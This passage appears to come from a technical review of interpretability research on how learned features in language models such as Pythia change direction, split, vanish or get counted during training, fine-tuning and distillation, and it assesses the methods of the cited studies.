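The sharp turn is weak evidence that the network changed how it encoded a stored concept. These features barely existed before step 1,000, so their earlier vectors were short and may have been mostly noise. The slow turning afterwards is better evidence, because the network encoded the features by then.

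Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate autoencoders at seven checkpoints and four layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They matched features from one checkpoint to the next if their activity on 20,000 tokens (words or word fragments) had a correlation of at least 0.5. They then selected the features they could match in at least four of the six later checkpoints, which gave 51 in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M.

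By step 1,000, these features already responded to much the same text as they did at the end of training. Their directions were still almost as different from their final directions as random ones would be, and moved toward them over the rest of training. This is probably the closest parallel in a language model to a concept that persists while its encoding changes. But the team selected the features for their stable responses, and the 51 are only 2% of the 2,408 features active in the smaller model at the end, so the result doesn't show how many features keep their meaning.

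The two studies seem to disagree about how similar the directions at step 1,000 are to the final ones. The timing of the checkpoints may explain this. Stecher and colleagues' second checkpoint falls at the turning point that Ge and colleagues found, and the third comes 9,000 steps later.

*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) used a continuous series of autoencoders and also found that feature directions kept drifting after the features had acquired a recognisable meaning, and settled only late in training. Three ways of matching features therefore provide evidence of slow, prolonged movement.

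### Old directions in the final network

Stecher and colleagues also tested whether the final network could still use the old directions. In the autoencoder for the final checkpoint, they replaced the directions of the selected features with those from step 1,000, then fed the autoencoder's output back into the network. The prediction loss rose by 0.96 nats in Pythia-160M, whose final loss was about 2.9 nats, and by 0.61 nats in Pythia-410M. Removing the features altogether raised the loss slightly less, by 0.90 and 0.52 nats, so the old directions were no more useful to the later layers than having no features.

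This looks like a frozen readout failing, but we can learn little from it about recognisable concepts. In Pythia-160M, 19 of the 51 features had no clear meaning and responded mostly to text such as broken characters and fragments of Chinese. Removing those 19 raised the loss by 0.91 nats. Removing the other 32, which had clear meanings, raised it by only 0.001, so the test could not show whether their old directions still worked.

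A network can also change which features it uses for a task. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on checkpoints of three models with about a billion parameters each, and estimated how much each feature contributed to subject-verb agreement. In Pythia-1B, they compared checkpoints after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. The network's use of a feature for the word fragment "man" lapsed and then returned, with 52% of the feature's total effect at the first checkpoint, 1% at the second and 46% at the third. In OLMo-1B, another of the models, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the activations kept changing up to 3 trillion.

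### An abrupt change in one layer

The most abrupt change in these studies happened in the last layer of Pythia-160M. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the largest value in that layer's activations fell from 108 to 15, while their average length rose from 62 to 99. The effective rank, which roughly counts the directions that carry most of the variation, fell from 84 to 28, and to 13 by the end of training. Stecher and colleagues saw no similar collapse in the other three layers they measured, and the model's loss on new text kept falling throughout.

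These measurements come straight from the activations, so they don't depend on an autoencoder. It is harder to determine what happened to the features. The number of active features in the autoencoder fell from 612 to 39, but the autoencoder had stopped working. Replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's output gave worse predictions than replacing them with their average. Training the autoencoder ten times longer hardly helped.

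It is also unclear whether this was a phase change in the sense of the toy model. The two checkpoints are 40,000 steps apart, so the change may have been gradual. Stecher and colleagues also did not compare the losses of competing arrangements. The last layer they measured in Pythia-410M did not collapse.

### Changes that come from the measurement

Ge and colleagues appear to have compared directions without first rotating the checkpoints to match each other, so some of the slow turning they saw could be the whole hidden space rotating.

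They also calculated feature dimensionality, which rotation does not affect. Its total fell and then rose around the turning point, so the estimated arrangement changed there. In Pythia-160M, the total eventually reached about 70% of the 768 dimensions. A set of 98,304 random directions of equal length, as many as the crosscoder had features, would reach 99%, so the 70% is not evidence of regular shapes. The total may be lower than for random directions because related features cluster, or because a few features have much longer directions than the rest.

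Autoencoders trained on the same network can learn different features even if they differ only in their random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features appeared under different seeds. If someone fitted autoencoders with different seeds to two identical checkpoints, most features would seem to have died and been replaced.

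This problem affects Stecher and colleagues' counts of births and deaths more than their long-lived features, which had to survive several matches. When they repeated the analysis with other seeds, the number of long-lived features varied by at most 12%, though the features themselves may have differed.

A crosscoder removes the need to match separate lists of features from different checkpoints, but it relies largely on each feature responding to the same inputs at every checkpoint. If the responses change, the crosscoder may split one concept into several features. Ge and colleagues found three features that responded to long repeated passages, each present during a different period of training. After step 2,000, almost every checkpoint had exactly one feature of this kind, but larger crosscoders divided the concept among more features over time. These features were probably one concept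 whose responses shifted slightly, which made it look as if one feature vanished and another appeared.

Crosscoders also penalise the length of each direction, which can make a weakly encoded feature seem absent from a checkpoint. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) addresses errors caused by enforcing sparsity, and compares two ways of enforcing it in crosscoders trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B.

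**Curved features.** A concept may also need more than one direction. The months of the year form a circle, which an autoencoder could cover with 12 directions spaced 30° apart or 24 spaced 15° apart. If it used 12 for one checkpoint and 24 for the next, 12 features would seem to have appeared even though the circle hadn't changed.

A good score for an autoencoder doesn't rule out these errors. Shi and colleagues describe autoencoders that scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, even though their directions had to stay close to their random starting values.

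### Fixed tools on a changed network

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further for a particular purpose, so readouts fitted beforehand may stop working. A frozen readout can still work after a feature's direction turns moderately, as Tsatsos found with probes for harmful requests. But even a working readout can give a misleading measure of how much the model uses the feature.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied one fixed autoencoder to every checkpoint of a model's reinforcement learning run. It measured how much each feature's average activity changed from the first checkpoint to the last, and interpreted an increase as amplification and a decrease as suppression.

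The same decrease can occur when a feature's direction turns. Suppose the direction turns by 35°, the largest turn that Tsatsos found, while the autoencoder still measures the feature along its old direction. The measured activity falls to 82% of its old value (cos 35°), even if the model encodes the feature as strongly as before. If the autoencoder also sets weak activity to zero, the feature may seem to disappear on some inputs. Fitting a new autoencoder would help to distinguish a turned direction from a weaker encoding, but its features would again have to be matched to the old ones.

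*Learning to Read Out* (2026) made a comparison of this kind during the pretraining of Pythia-160M, using the matrix that turns the model's last hidden layer into next-token predictions. This matrix is a separate readout, which the toy model lacks. An autoencoder fitted to the final version of the matrix failed on early versions. Autoencoders fitted to each version separately could reconstruct it, but they needed far more features active at a time. A single tool fitted to 32 versions together worked on both early and late ones. The early matrices therefore did have structure to find, but much of it had a different form from the structure in the final matrix.

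In the vision transformer where Masip and colleagues found that old encodings had mostly faded, the feature directions in the layer just before the output had become shorter. Growing overlap was probably not the main cause, because the features' capacity there stayed fairly stable once the team removed the effect of length. In two earlier layers, the features gained capacity and their directions became longer, so the same kind of continued training can weaken an encoding in one layer and strengthen it in another. Overlap increased more when the network had to use one classifier for all the classes.

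Stecher and colleagues predict that fine-tuning a language model will change the directions of long-lived features without changing what those features respond to. They have not yet tested this. A good test would compare each feature's responses, direction and overlaps with other features before and after fine-tuning, using autoencoders trained from several random seeds.

### Counting features and finding stages

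*Superposition as Lossy Compression* avoids matching features by counting them. It fits a sparse autoencoder and calculates each feature's share pᵢ of the total activity. The effective number of features is then

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

If five features are equally active, each has a share of 1/5 and F is 5. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition, which is 2.5 for five such features in two neurons. In toy models, this measure correlated at 0.94 with the known degree of superposition.

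The same count dropped sharply during grokking. In Pythia-70M, a fully trained language model, it varied between layers, peaking in the early ones and then declining. This comparison is between layers, so it doesn't show a change over time.

The count also ignores the angles between directions. Five equally active features have F = 5 whether they form a pentagon or a triangle plus two directions at right angles to each other. F can therefore stay the same when the shape changes, though a sudden drop in F is evidence that the network has changed what it stores or how unevenly it uses its features.

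Ge and colleagues found two broad stages in the training of their language models. In the first, the loss fell quickly as the models learned how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow which. It came close to the lowest value possible from those statistics alone. Most features formed only in the second stage. Similarly, one of the toy networks learned a linear solution before its six features formed an octahedron.

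The local learning coefficient could make this comparison more precise. Ge and colleagues cite methods for estimating it in large networks, but they used loss, token statistics and feature directions instead. Estimating the coefficient at the same 32 checkpoints would show whether complexity rises as features form, as it did in the toy model when squares became pentagons. It would not show whether any particular group of features had changed shape.

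### Clusters and circles instead of polytopes

None of these studies reports a jump from one polytope to another in a language model. Prieto and colleagues point out that researchers have instead found clusters of related features and features arranged in circles, such as those for the months of the year. Constructive interference between correlated features would produce both.

The figures from Pythia-160M also limit how common digons could be. Ge and colleagues reported only the total dimensionality, which was about 540. Each feature in a digon has a dimensionality of 1/2, so at most about 1,080 of the crosscoder's 98,304 features could belong to digons, even if every other feature had a dimensionality of zero. There could still be a few hundred digons, but most of the crosscoder's features cannot be in one.

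Small shapes would also be hard to find. To recognise a pentagon, a researcher needs all five features and good estimates of their directions. If the autoencoder misses one feature or splits another in two, the measured angles are no longer regular. The lack of reported polytopes is therefore only moderate evidence that language models don't contain any.

Clusters and circles suggest that the arrangement of features in a language model depends on which concepts occur together. If so, training on new text with different correlations could change the arrangement while the network still stores all the concepts. No one knows whether the change would be sudden.

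### A critical width in distilled models

Width is easier to test than correlation because researchers can train copies of a model with hidden layers of different sizes. In *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) did this with distillation, which trains a student network to match a teacher's outputs. They argued that a student narrower than a critical width must drop some of the teacher's features.

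The teacher was Pythia-410M, which has a width of 1,024. In one of its middle layers, an autoencoder found 28,665 features, of which an average of 218 were active at a time. The formula for the critical width is equivalent to the one that Guo and colleagues derived for the toy model:

218 × log(28,665/218) ≈ 1,065

Two other layers gave 1,147 and 1,186. Sarkar and Deka then trained five students with the same number of layers as the teacher.

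| Student width | Features that fit, by the formula | Loss per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3,446 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 6,892 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 13,784 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 20,676 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 27,568 | 0.586 |

The loss fell smoothly as the students became wider. But even the widest student was below the predicted critical width, so the experiment could not show a change there. In the toy model, the transition came at a width about a third greater than the formula predicts. If the same were true for these students, the critical width would be near 1,400.

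The teacher is also below its own critical width. By the formula, it has room for about 1,100 fewer features than the autoencoder found. The formula may be slightly too strict, because it assumes nearly random directions, or the autoencoder may have counted some features more than once, because autoencoders are known to split features.

Sarkar and Deka explained the losses as the sum of two parts, one from dropped features and one that doesn't depend on width. They used the widest student to measure the second part, which was 0.586 nats, and attributed it to the architecture. That seems unlikely, since this student had the same width and depth as the teacher and could in principle have copied it exactly. Incomplete training is a more natural explanation. The students trained for 30,000 steps, and another 10,000 steps lowered the narrowest student's loss by 2.8%.

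With this constant part included, a fit to the five losses explained 99.3% of their variation. This is weaker evidence for the fitted formula than it may seem, because the formula had two adjustable parameters and the losses form a smooth curve. A power law with no critical width fitted slightly better.

Sarkar and Deka also fitted new linear probes to the teacher and three students for six broad concepts, such as whether a text is in French or about sport. By the formula, the narrowest student had lost 88% of the teacher's features. Yet its probes were nearly as accurate as the teacher's:

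| Concept | Teacher | Student of width 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| French | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| Code | 84.0% | 86.9% |
| Sport | 96.5% | 94.1% |
| Law | 97.8% | 97.4% |
| Medicine | 97.6% | 97.1% |

Sarkar and Deka suggest that hundreds of narrower features support each of these concepts, so a student can lose many of them and still represent the broad one. The probes don't test that explanation directly, because nobody checked which narrow features survived. The probes also used activations averaged over a whole passage, which makes a broad topic easy to detect. A student could pass this test after losing the distinction between two sports or two medicines, much as a toy network loses the distinction between two correlated features when it merges them.
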